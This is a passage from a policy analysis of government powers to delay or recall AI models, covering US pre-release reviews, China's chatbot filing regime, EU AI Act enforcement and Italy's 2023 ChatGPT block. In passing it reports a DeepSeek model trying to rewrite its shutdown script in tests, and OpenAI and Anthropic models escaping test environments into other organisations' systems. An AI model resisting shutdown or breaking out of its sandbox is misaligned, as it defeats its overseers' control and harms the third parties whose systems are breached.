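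A delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time well. The 13 days gave CAISI time to test the safeguards, OpenAI time to fix any problems found, and the partners time to repair their own systems. Neither the government nor OpenAI has shown that the tests led to any change, so outsiders can see the delay's drawbacks but cannot tell what it achieved. Finding out will be hard, because officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

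The argument from length also depends on the delay being short. The order limits the government's access to 30 days but doesn't limit how long only partners have the model, and OpenAI agreed to a preview with no fixed end date. Customers can plan more easily for a wait they know will last 30 days than for an open-ended one that turns out to last 13 days.

The case for keeping the tests secret is stronger. A published test would show attackers what reviewers do not check, and developers could train a model to do well on the questions without making it safer. The Next Web notes that the administration has not made this case in public. It also justifies much less secrecy than the government has imposed, because publishing deadlines and appeal procedures would not help attackers.

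### What officials could publish

| Part of the framework | Would publication help attackers? | Public by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, attack methods and scoring | Yes | Nothing |
| Flaws found in a particular model | Yes, until someone fixes them | Nothing |
| Kinds of ability that lead to a review, and the standard of proof | Very little | Only that the benchmark concerns cyber operations |
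| Who decides, how long they have, and what follows if they run out of time | No | The NSA's role and the 30 days, but not what follows |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | No | Nothing |
| Names of trusted partners | Possibly | Few |
| Number, length and outcome of reviews | No | Only what companies and the press disclose |

Publishing the partners' names is harder to justify than publishing the criteria, because thieves could use a list of every organisation with early access to a powerful cyber model to find places to steal it from. Officials could publish the criteria and the number of partners at once, and the names after the model's general release.

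If the threshold is published, a developer might adjust a model to score just below it. De Mooy suggests following export controls on computing hardware, which use public performance figures to show companies when the rules apply, while the government keeps its own assessment methods classified. For AI, developers could use a public measure of computing power or ability to find out before they finish training whether to expect a review, and a secret test could then decide the result.

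De Mooy also proposes that a developer be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would reverse the default that Ball described, because officials would have to act to prolong a delay. Like any time-limited hold, it would work only if CAISI had the capacity to finish its reviews on time. Annual figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews would show whether the testers were keeping up.

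## China's approval of chatbots before release, and the race between countries

Since 15 August 2023, companies have needed approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. The White House disavowed such a requirement almost three years later. Opponents of giving governments the power to stop models can point to the political censorship that China's rule enforces. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models under that rule.

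### How a service gets approval

The rule grew out of a duty to report algorithms after launch. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes regulations of March 2022 that gave the provider of an influential recommendation algorithm ten working days after launch to report it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI requires any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

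According to AppInChina's commercial guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company must file a model that it built, fine-tuned or hosts itself, and the filing goes through both provincial and national review. An application that only calls an already filed model needs just a registration, which the CAC's provincial office handles.

The company tests its own model first. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System*, another commercial guide, lists the main tests:

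- at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk;
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot must refuse, with a refusal rate of 95% or more;
- at least 500 questions that it must not refuse, with a refusal rate of 5% or less.

The third test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Regulators then try the service themselves. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's podcast *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies give the CAC accounts and online access for testing but have not historically had to hand over the weights.

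Waiting times have probably fallen. In 2023, according to Sheehan, companies held up releases for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and found that the process typically took two to five months. In February 2026, Beijing's city authorities said they had cut their average to two months by guiding applicants individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Tech Jacks Solutions still quotes three to six months, but it is a consultancy and benefits if the process looks slow.

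The number of approved services has grown steadily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that 446 services completed filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748, alongside 435 registered applications. By 30 June 2026 the CAC counted 988 filings and 598 registrations, so filings averaged about 40 a month in the first half of 2026, slightly more than in 2025. These figures count only successes, so they don't show how many applicants failed, gave up or changed their product to get through.

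Enforcement has also become more formal. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* says that Beijing formalised the data-filtering and testing rules in November 2025. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, and that app stores must now check compliance before listing a service. Companion chatbots that imitate people need a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. However, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the national standard, expresses doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts because Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

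### An approval rule built for censorship

Most compliance work concerns politics. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, far more than the minimum in the commercial guides. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. According to the same report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, a service must cut off a user who asks improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* records that official guidance from that year told companies to collect thousands of sensitive keywords, on subjects such as "inciting the subversion of state power", and to update them weekly. Specialised agencies now help companies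 pass the tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* headline carried by Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*.

China's approval rule affects what its chatbots say. Desmarais (2026), in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* that found Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. The rule also affects people outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave the official line on China's political system and territorial claims when asked in Chinese from test accounts set to New York.

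An approval power can clearly serve censorship, but the Chinese case doesn't show that a power created for safety becomes a tool for it. Beijing set out to control speech, so its rule covers services that can influence public opinion, whatever the underlying model can do. An American statute that applied only to models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities would start with a different purpose and trigger.

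The Chinese case is more worrying as evidence of how easily officials can extend an existing approval system. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could add tests of dangerous abilities to the filing process by writing new technical standards, with no new legal theory. An agency that began with cyber tests could add political ones in the same way if its statute used only broad terms such as "unacceptable risks". This would be harder if the statute gave a closed list of abilities that officials may test, or if courts were willing to strike down additions.

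### What the tests leave out

The Chinese assessment barely covers catastrophic risk. Sheehan said on the ChinaTalk podcast in the summer of 2026 that the required tests did not include cyber abilities. According to ChinaTalk's essay *China's Mythos Moment*, the government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities, and Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 in July apparently without close scrutiny. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, names loss of control as a risk and recommends circuit breakers under human authority, but it is not binding.

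Foreign tests of one Chinese model suggest that models with weak safeguards can get through China's approval process. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, was among the first Chinese start-ups to file for approval. CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 let the model help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on American models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

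One reason for the gap is that Chinese regulators approve a service, which includes the provider's own filters. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. In a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

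Chinese companies have begun to fill part of the gap themselves. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to finish safety work. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before it published the weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 3 December DeepSeek announced that it would approve online use and open weights separately, so a model cleared for its website won't automatically qualify for download.

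The CAC also told MiniMax, another developer, to add safeguards against generating malicious code during a campaign against problematic AI applications. Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to its existing approval process. It has the staff, the filing channel and regular meetings with the companies, all of which American officials lacked in June 2026.

### Why Chinese developers kept up

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, use China's record to argue that pre-release review can coexist with a fast-moving industry, without making a country fall behind in the race. They note that more than 700 models had completed filing by the end of 2025 while Chinese developers closed in on the frontier. This refutes the strongest claim against regulation, that any approval rule will leave a country far behind, but it is much weaker evidence about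 the effects of testing each new frontier model for danger.

The Chinese rule seldom delays a new frontier model, because the registry tracks families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and Sheehan notes that companies list far fewer models with the CAC than they publish online. A developer may wait several months for its first filing and then release improved versions for years. In the American reviews of 2026, by contrast, officials picked out the newest and strongest models.

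The system also doesn't cover internal use or overseas operations, so a developer can train its next model, use the current one in research and serve customers abroad while a filing is pending at home. Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, told ChinaTalk that no Chinese company had ever skipped registration or an informal warning to regulators before a public release. Companies therefore consider regulators' views, but this is a much lighter burden than a fresh examination.

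In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Chinese start-ups have too few advanced chips to serve many users while training new models. Publishing weights lets others run the models on their own chips, and the start-ups still gain attention, investors and staff. This is another reason a rule that delays a chatbot at home harms such a company less than it would harm OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on selling access to models they keep on their own servers.

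The state also pays companies to go through the process. Qian found that dozens of cities offered between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing, and some also gave vouchers for computing power. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, so a large award could cover that entire cost. An essay in Lawfare stresses that companies must also register to sell in China. Firms that want vouchers or government contracts therefore have good reason to register. An American approval rule without subsidies would burden developers more than China's does.

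No one knows how Chinese developers would have done without the approval rule. American chip controls slowed them over the same period, but they could also learn from American models already on the market. Waiting for the first approvals delayed releases in 2023, when China was furthest from the frontier. A leading country has no one to copy, so delays may set it back more than they would a follower.

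### How long is the American lead?

The objection that a halt helps rivals depends partly on the size of the lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lead of closed models over open ones by finding the first public closed model to reach each open model's score on a common index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

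The gap varies a good deal with the date used. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Kimi had been available online since 24 October, when the gap was 53 days. Raschka's method covers only public models, and the companies may have had equally strong ones in private before release.

In cybersecurity, the lead looks longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's testing body, UK AISI, estimated that the gap for open-weight models was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

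Assessments of the same model can disagree. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, admirers thought it matched the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). CAISI's tests instead found that its overall ability was similar to that of a model OpenAI released six months earlier, in December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of an Anthropic model released four months earlier, in February. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with open models trailing most in cyber. Across all abilities, it found an average gap of four months from January 2026 to its analysis in May. An American official would be safest assuming a lead of two to four months overall and four to seven in cyber.

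### How much of the lead a halt uses up

A halt doesn't cost a country one day of lead for every day it lasts, because the developer goes on working. Let D be the number of days halted and s the share of the developer's progress that depends on having the model on the market. The lead lost is then:

lead lost = D × s

The value of s ranges from zero, where the developer improves its next model just as fast during the halt, to 100%, where it makes no progress until the halt ends. The table applies this to the 18-day export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the 13-day delay of GPT-5.6. The percentages give the loss as a share of Raschka's 93-day figure for the lead.

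| Share of progress that depends on release | 18-day recall | 13-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 days (2%) | 1.3 days (1%) |
| 50% | 9 days (10%) | 6.5 days (7%) |
| 100% | 18 days (19%) | 13 days (14%) |

Even on the worst assumption, neither episode could have reduced the United States' lead by more than about a fifth. The 18-day recall would have reduced a six-month cyber lead by at most a tenth. A halt on one company leaves its American competitors free to continue, so if Google or OpenAI was close behind Anthropic, the national lead shrank by less than Anthropic's.

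Anthropic's later releases are consistent with a low share. Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two months after the controls ended, and that it scored above Fable 5. By December, Fable 5.2 led the index. Nobody can say whether these models would have come sooner without the recall, but Anthropic evidently stayed at the frontier despite it.

Repeated halts are a larger concern. Suppose the government held four major releases a year for 30 days each. If 10% of that time became lost progress, a developer would lose 12 days a year. At 50% it would lose 60 days, or about two-thirds of a 93-day lead, and at 100% it would lose 120 days and fall behind within ten months. These losses add up from year to year. They would be smaller to the extent that foreign developers learn from American models, because those developers could not copy a model while it was being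 held.

### What makes release matter more

No published study measures s, so the disagreement is largely about what goes into it. The most obvious part is revenue, which pays for chips and staff. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models is mainly about economics. A company with money in the bank can ignore 18 days of lost sales, but six months might force it to cut its next training run. The share therefore probably rises as a halt gets longer, in which case the simple formula understates the damage.

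User feedback matters more than it once did. Interconnects suggests that closed developers may be able to pull ahead by training their models directly on what users do with them. A limited preview like GPT-5.6's produces little such data. But after a recall of its newest model, a developer can still learn from how people use the older ones.

The design of a halt can also raise the share. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, which made it partly a restriction on internal use. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad. They overstate the effect when they conclude that such a ban locks out most of these companies' engineers, because the order exempted citizens and permanent residents, including those born abroad. Even so, a company that loses a substantial minority of its researchers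 for three weeks loses research as well as sales, and a halt power could avoid this by exempting staff.

The formula also leaves out customers who don't come back. The day after the recall, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware in any country. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the recall changed only how it marketed the model. Chinese open models were already gaining ground, and by 2026 they accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models. Still, a foreign company that has seen an American model disappear without warning has a reason to choose one that nobody can switch off. A published process with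 notice periods would keep more of these customers than a shorter halt would.

### Stopping release and stopping development

None of the halts so far stopped Anthropic, OpenAI or any Chinese company from training its next model. Because research continues during such a halt, a country's laboratories can keep their lead over foreign rivals. But the country loses its lead in publicly available models once the halt lasts longer than the time by which its rivals trail. If the United States had blocked its best models for more than 93 days, the strongest model available to American businesses might have been Chinese, even though American laboratories still had better ones.

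A power over development would use up far more of the lead. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This restricts internal use, so the delay depends on how much progress comes from using the new model in research. If nearly all of it did, each wait would use up between two-thirds and nearly all of a 93-day lead, unless foreign developers waited too. If researchers could do most of their work with older models, each wait would use up much less. Supporters can argue that using up some of the lead is the point, because a lead protects nobody if nobody uses it to improve safety.

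Rivals' progress also limits how long a halt can protect the public. If open models reach a given cyber ability six months after closed ones, blocking an American model keeps that ability from attackers for at most about six months. Defenders would have to repair their systems in that time and deliver updates to users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

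A country that halts a model loses less of its lead if its rival also restrains its own developers, and Beijing has the means to restrain China's. Webster concludes that Chinese officials could have stopped the open release of models such as Kimi K3 and evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. In October they proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The new controls would not cover online access from abroad.

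China's rules restrained political speech, and the October proposals concern who may take Chinese technology abroad. Neither requires a Chinese developer to hold back a model because it is dangerous, so Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far in treating the rules as the reciprocity that American developers had said they were waiting for. If the American government halts a model, it can expect some Chinese companies to delay releasing their own weights, as Z.ai did, but it can't rely on them to do so.

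## Europe: Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT and the AI Act's power to withdraw models

Chinese regulators examine chatbots before release, whereas European authorities have intervened afterward. In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used privacy law to keep ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce a power written specifically to halt AI models, though by early December it had publicly done no more than ask companies for information. Opponents expect developers to respond to such powers by keeping models out of Europe, or by using them only inside the company, where regulators see less.

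### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president issued an emergency order that barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. He gave four grounds. OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no adequate legal basis for collecting it in bulk to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI didn't check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days earlier, a bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details.

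OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT without processing its users' data, so it responded to the order by blocking visitors from Italy and refunding subscribers there, although the order did not tell it to switch the service off. Anthropic was in a similar position in June 2026, when an order about foreigners led it to withdraw two models from everyone. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the Garante's order disproportionate, which suggests that the authority was not acting on the cabinet's wishes.

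On 12 April the Garante published the conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, given Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training, and let people ask it to delete false information about them. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. That check relied on their honesty, and the Garante told OpenAI to build a better one by the end of September.

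The legal case lasted much longer than the block. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The 2023 order had changed OpenAI's conduct almost three years before a court finished reviewing the case. The American order of 2026 also had its effect before any judge could rule on it.

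### What the block did to programmers

The block was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University measured the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italians' output after the block with the change elsewhere over the same days, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

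Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined daily Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures closely followed Italy's. After the block, Italians turned to tools for bypassing censorship significantly more than this comparison predicted.

Many programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT by the time output recovered, so the quick recovery doesn't show that they could easily do without it. The study mostly measures the disruption while people found a way round the block. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and is unlikely to have accounted for anywhere near half of programmers' output.

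*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study by the same two economists, found more mixed effects. It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of their code as well as the quantity. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. One possible explanation is that beginners had wasted time on wrong answers that experts would have spotted. Both studies concern the ChatGPT of early 2023, so they are weak evidence of what a company would lose if a 2026 model it used in its daily work were withdrawn.

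The rise in bypass tools matters more when a government is trying to stop a dangerous model. People who want to misuse a model have more reason than most to disguise their location, so a block in one country gives little protection against them. The block can still put pressure on the developer, which loses most of its ordinary customers there. That was enough for the Garante, which wanted to change how OpenAI treated personal data.

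### From an information request to a withdrawal

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models bind any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are dangers large enough to affect the whole Union. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that these developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The developer evaluates the model before release, and no one else has to approve it.

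The European Commission's online edition of the AI Act sets out the three main steps of enforcement in *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

| Step | What allows it | Safeguards for the developer | What can lead to a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline | Ignoring the request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
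| Evaluation of the model | The information is insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | The AI Office first consults a board of member states; a request for access gives reasons and a deadline | Refusing access |
| Measures, up to withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter | Not doing what the Commission asked |

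The maximum fine at each of these steps is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover. A developer that earned more than that from a model in Europe might prefer to pay the fine, unless the Commission could fine it again for continuing to refuse to comply.

The Commission can order an evaluation after a formal warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Companies that build products on a model can also complain that its developer has broken the rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). By contrast, Amazon had to rely on a phone call when it warned the White House about Claude Fable 5.

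The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets procedural rules, took effect on 10 August. It lets the Commission request the weights of a model it is evaluating, the equipment that runs the model, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the testers do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the past year.

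Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition. Read literally, it would let the Commission request a recall, the harshest measure, without evaluating the model. Lawmakers may have assumed that officials would try milder measures first, but the text doesn't require them to.

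The article also uses only the word "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and disclose the documents it relies on. Lawyers and technical experts outside the company can see most of the remaining file without redactions. The EU's Court of Justice can then review the fine in full. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

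### The procedure and the letter

If the new powers had applied in June 2026 and Amazon had reported its bypass of Fable's safeguards to Brussels instead of Washington, European officials following the ordinary procedure would have had time to reproduce the bypass and test it on rival models. The Commerce Department did not do this before it acted. Fable would also have stayed on sale for weeks while the European officials worked.

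The Commission can act faster by ordering urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission must find, on first examination, that the developer has broken the Act. Under these rules, officials would have had to say which duty Anthropic appeared to have breached, whereas Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The European requirement may not be hard to meet, because the duty to reduce systemic risk is broad enough to cover most serious dangers.

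Developers have the fewest safeguards on this fast route. The rules guarantee no hearing before an interim order and set no limit on how long it lasts. One of the Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, gives developers the procedural rights in an older regulation on product safety. That regulation requires authorities to give reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, with an exception for urgent cases. A developer could also challenge the interim power itself, because Articles 91 to 93 don't mention it and the Commission added it in rules meant to settle procedure.

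A European order would have affected fewer people than the American one. It would have applied only to the EU market, so Anthropic could have kept serving customers elsewhere and its foreign researchers could have kept working. Attackers outside Europe would also have kept access, as would attackers in Europe who disguised their location.

Neither system specifies in advance how a developer can resume operating a stopped model. Perez found that none of the seven instruments with binding stop rules fully specifies when a stopped system may resume operation. The Garante did better in 2023, since it published its conditions within two weeks of the order and lifted the block when OpenAI met the first of them.

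The procedure also depends on staff. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety, according to Ana Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. In July, Henna Virkkunen announced a plan to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, aiming to have it running by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then, officials may have to choose between waiting for a slow evaluation and acting without one.

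### Why some models reached Europe late

Companies have often released AI products in Europe later than elsewhere, but the best-documented delays had little to do with the AI Act.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Reached the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, in limited form | The same regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
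| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | The "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition rules on opening up its devices to rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |

Privacy law clearly explains the first two delays. Meta's reason for withholding its image models was vaguer, but the company told Axios in 2024 that the problem was training on European users' data under privacy law, not the AI Act. Its release of other models supports this. In July 2024 Meta released its largest text model in the EU, although training it took more than 10^25 operations, the amount above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The image models it then withheld were much smaller. But Meta planned to offer them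 in the United Kingdom, which has nearly the same privacy law, so uncertainty about how EU regulators would apply the law probably deterred it more than the law itself did.

Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs months before they could use it on iPhones. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, covered Apple's operating systems for iPhones and iPads but not the one for Macs. The AI Act would have applied equally to Macs and iPhones, so it does not explain the difference.

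The dates also make the AI Act an unlikely cause. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all the launches in the table, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies may have held back in anticipation of these duties, and in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Act's Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainties. But Sora was also unavailable at first in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply.

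Europeans had limited access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 because Anthropic decided which organisations could use them and the US government then restricted foreign access. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The US government therefore held the halt power that kept a frontier model from European companies that summer.

A developer may also formally leave a market while people there keep using its model. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, so the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's published weights.

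These cases don't show how developers will respond to the AI Act now that the Commission can enforce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would earn €100 million in Europe, and that a recall would wipe out those earnings and cost another €150 million in refunds and damage to the developer's reputation. Releasing the model would still be profitable on average if the chance of a recall was below 40%. A rarely used power with clear conditions should therefore keep few models out of Europe. If the conditions are vague, developers could overestimate the chance of a recall, and an unsure developer could delay release for a few months to learn more, which would cost much less than leaving the market permanently.

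### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act creates another way to avoid a recall by exempting much of what happens before release. The exemption, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. A separate exemption covers models developed solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, also leaves out models that companies use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. Lawmakers wrote these exceptions to protect scientific freedom and innovation, but the exceptions could also leave regulators unable to act against a dangerous unreleased model.

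The Commission reads the Act more broadly. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that duties to control systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, beginning with its main training run. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. If a report was due, the Commission must think that at least some of the Act's duties cover testing.

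Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that the Act may begin to apply once a company deploys a system internally, because "putting into service" can include the company's own use. Training and experiments before that point would stay exempt. On this view, the Act could cover a model that a developer's staff use every day to write software, but not the same model in a laboratory test.

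The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape into another company's systems fits the definition badly, even though it has real-world effects. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that lawyers had reached no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over unreleased models, partly because the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as placing them on the market.

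Even under the Commission's reading, officials can't withdraw a model that nobody outside the company can use, and Article 93 does not let them suspend internal use as such. They could instead ask for measures to reduce the risk once an evaluation had raised serious concern. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that these might include restricting the model's internet access until the developer solves the safety problems. Pandit also pointed out that a developer can shut down the model and say that it now uses a different one.

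A developer that expects regulators to recall a model therefore has some reason to keep it in-house, where it can still speed up research. This incentive is weak for a company that needs the revenue from sales, and stronger for one whose models already do much of its research. The delays in the table are poor evidence that developers do this, because those companies released their products elsewhere. If the broad reading of the Act prevails, its duties would still apply to an internal model, so the main advantage of keeping it internal would be having no product to recall. Under the narrow reading, the developer could avoid both the duties and the recall.

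### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon have to choose between these readings. In August 2026 it took its first regulatory step under these rules by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies. They had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials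 asked, among other things, whether the companies' test environments could contain their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that officials were "currently assessing" the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such cases.

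Opening proceedings would not stop either company from doing anything, because proceedings lead to fines. The Commission could ask the companies to change their test environments without opening proceedings. If it fines them, they can ask the Court of Justice to decide whether the research exemption covers a test that ends inside someone else's computers.

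## Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Export controls apply to what leaves a country, whereas Europe's AI rules apply to models that enter its market. The Commerce Department export regulations behind the June 2026 recall had been used to restrict software before. Through most of the 1990s, the US government limited foreign sales of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Opponents predicted that encryption work would move abroad and that ordinary people would be left with weak protection, and both predictions came partly true.

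### From weapon to ordinary software

A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. An attacker who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A machine that needs three days to try every 56-bit key could try every 40-bit key in about four seconds.

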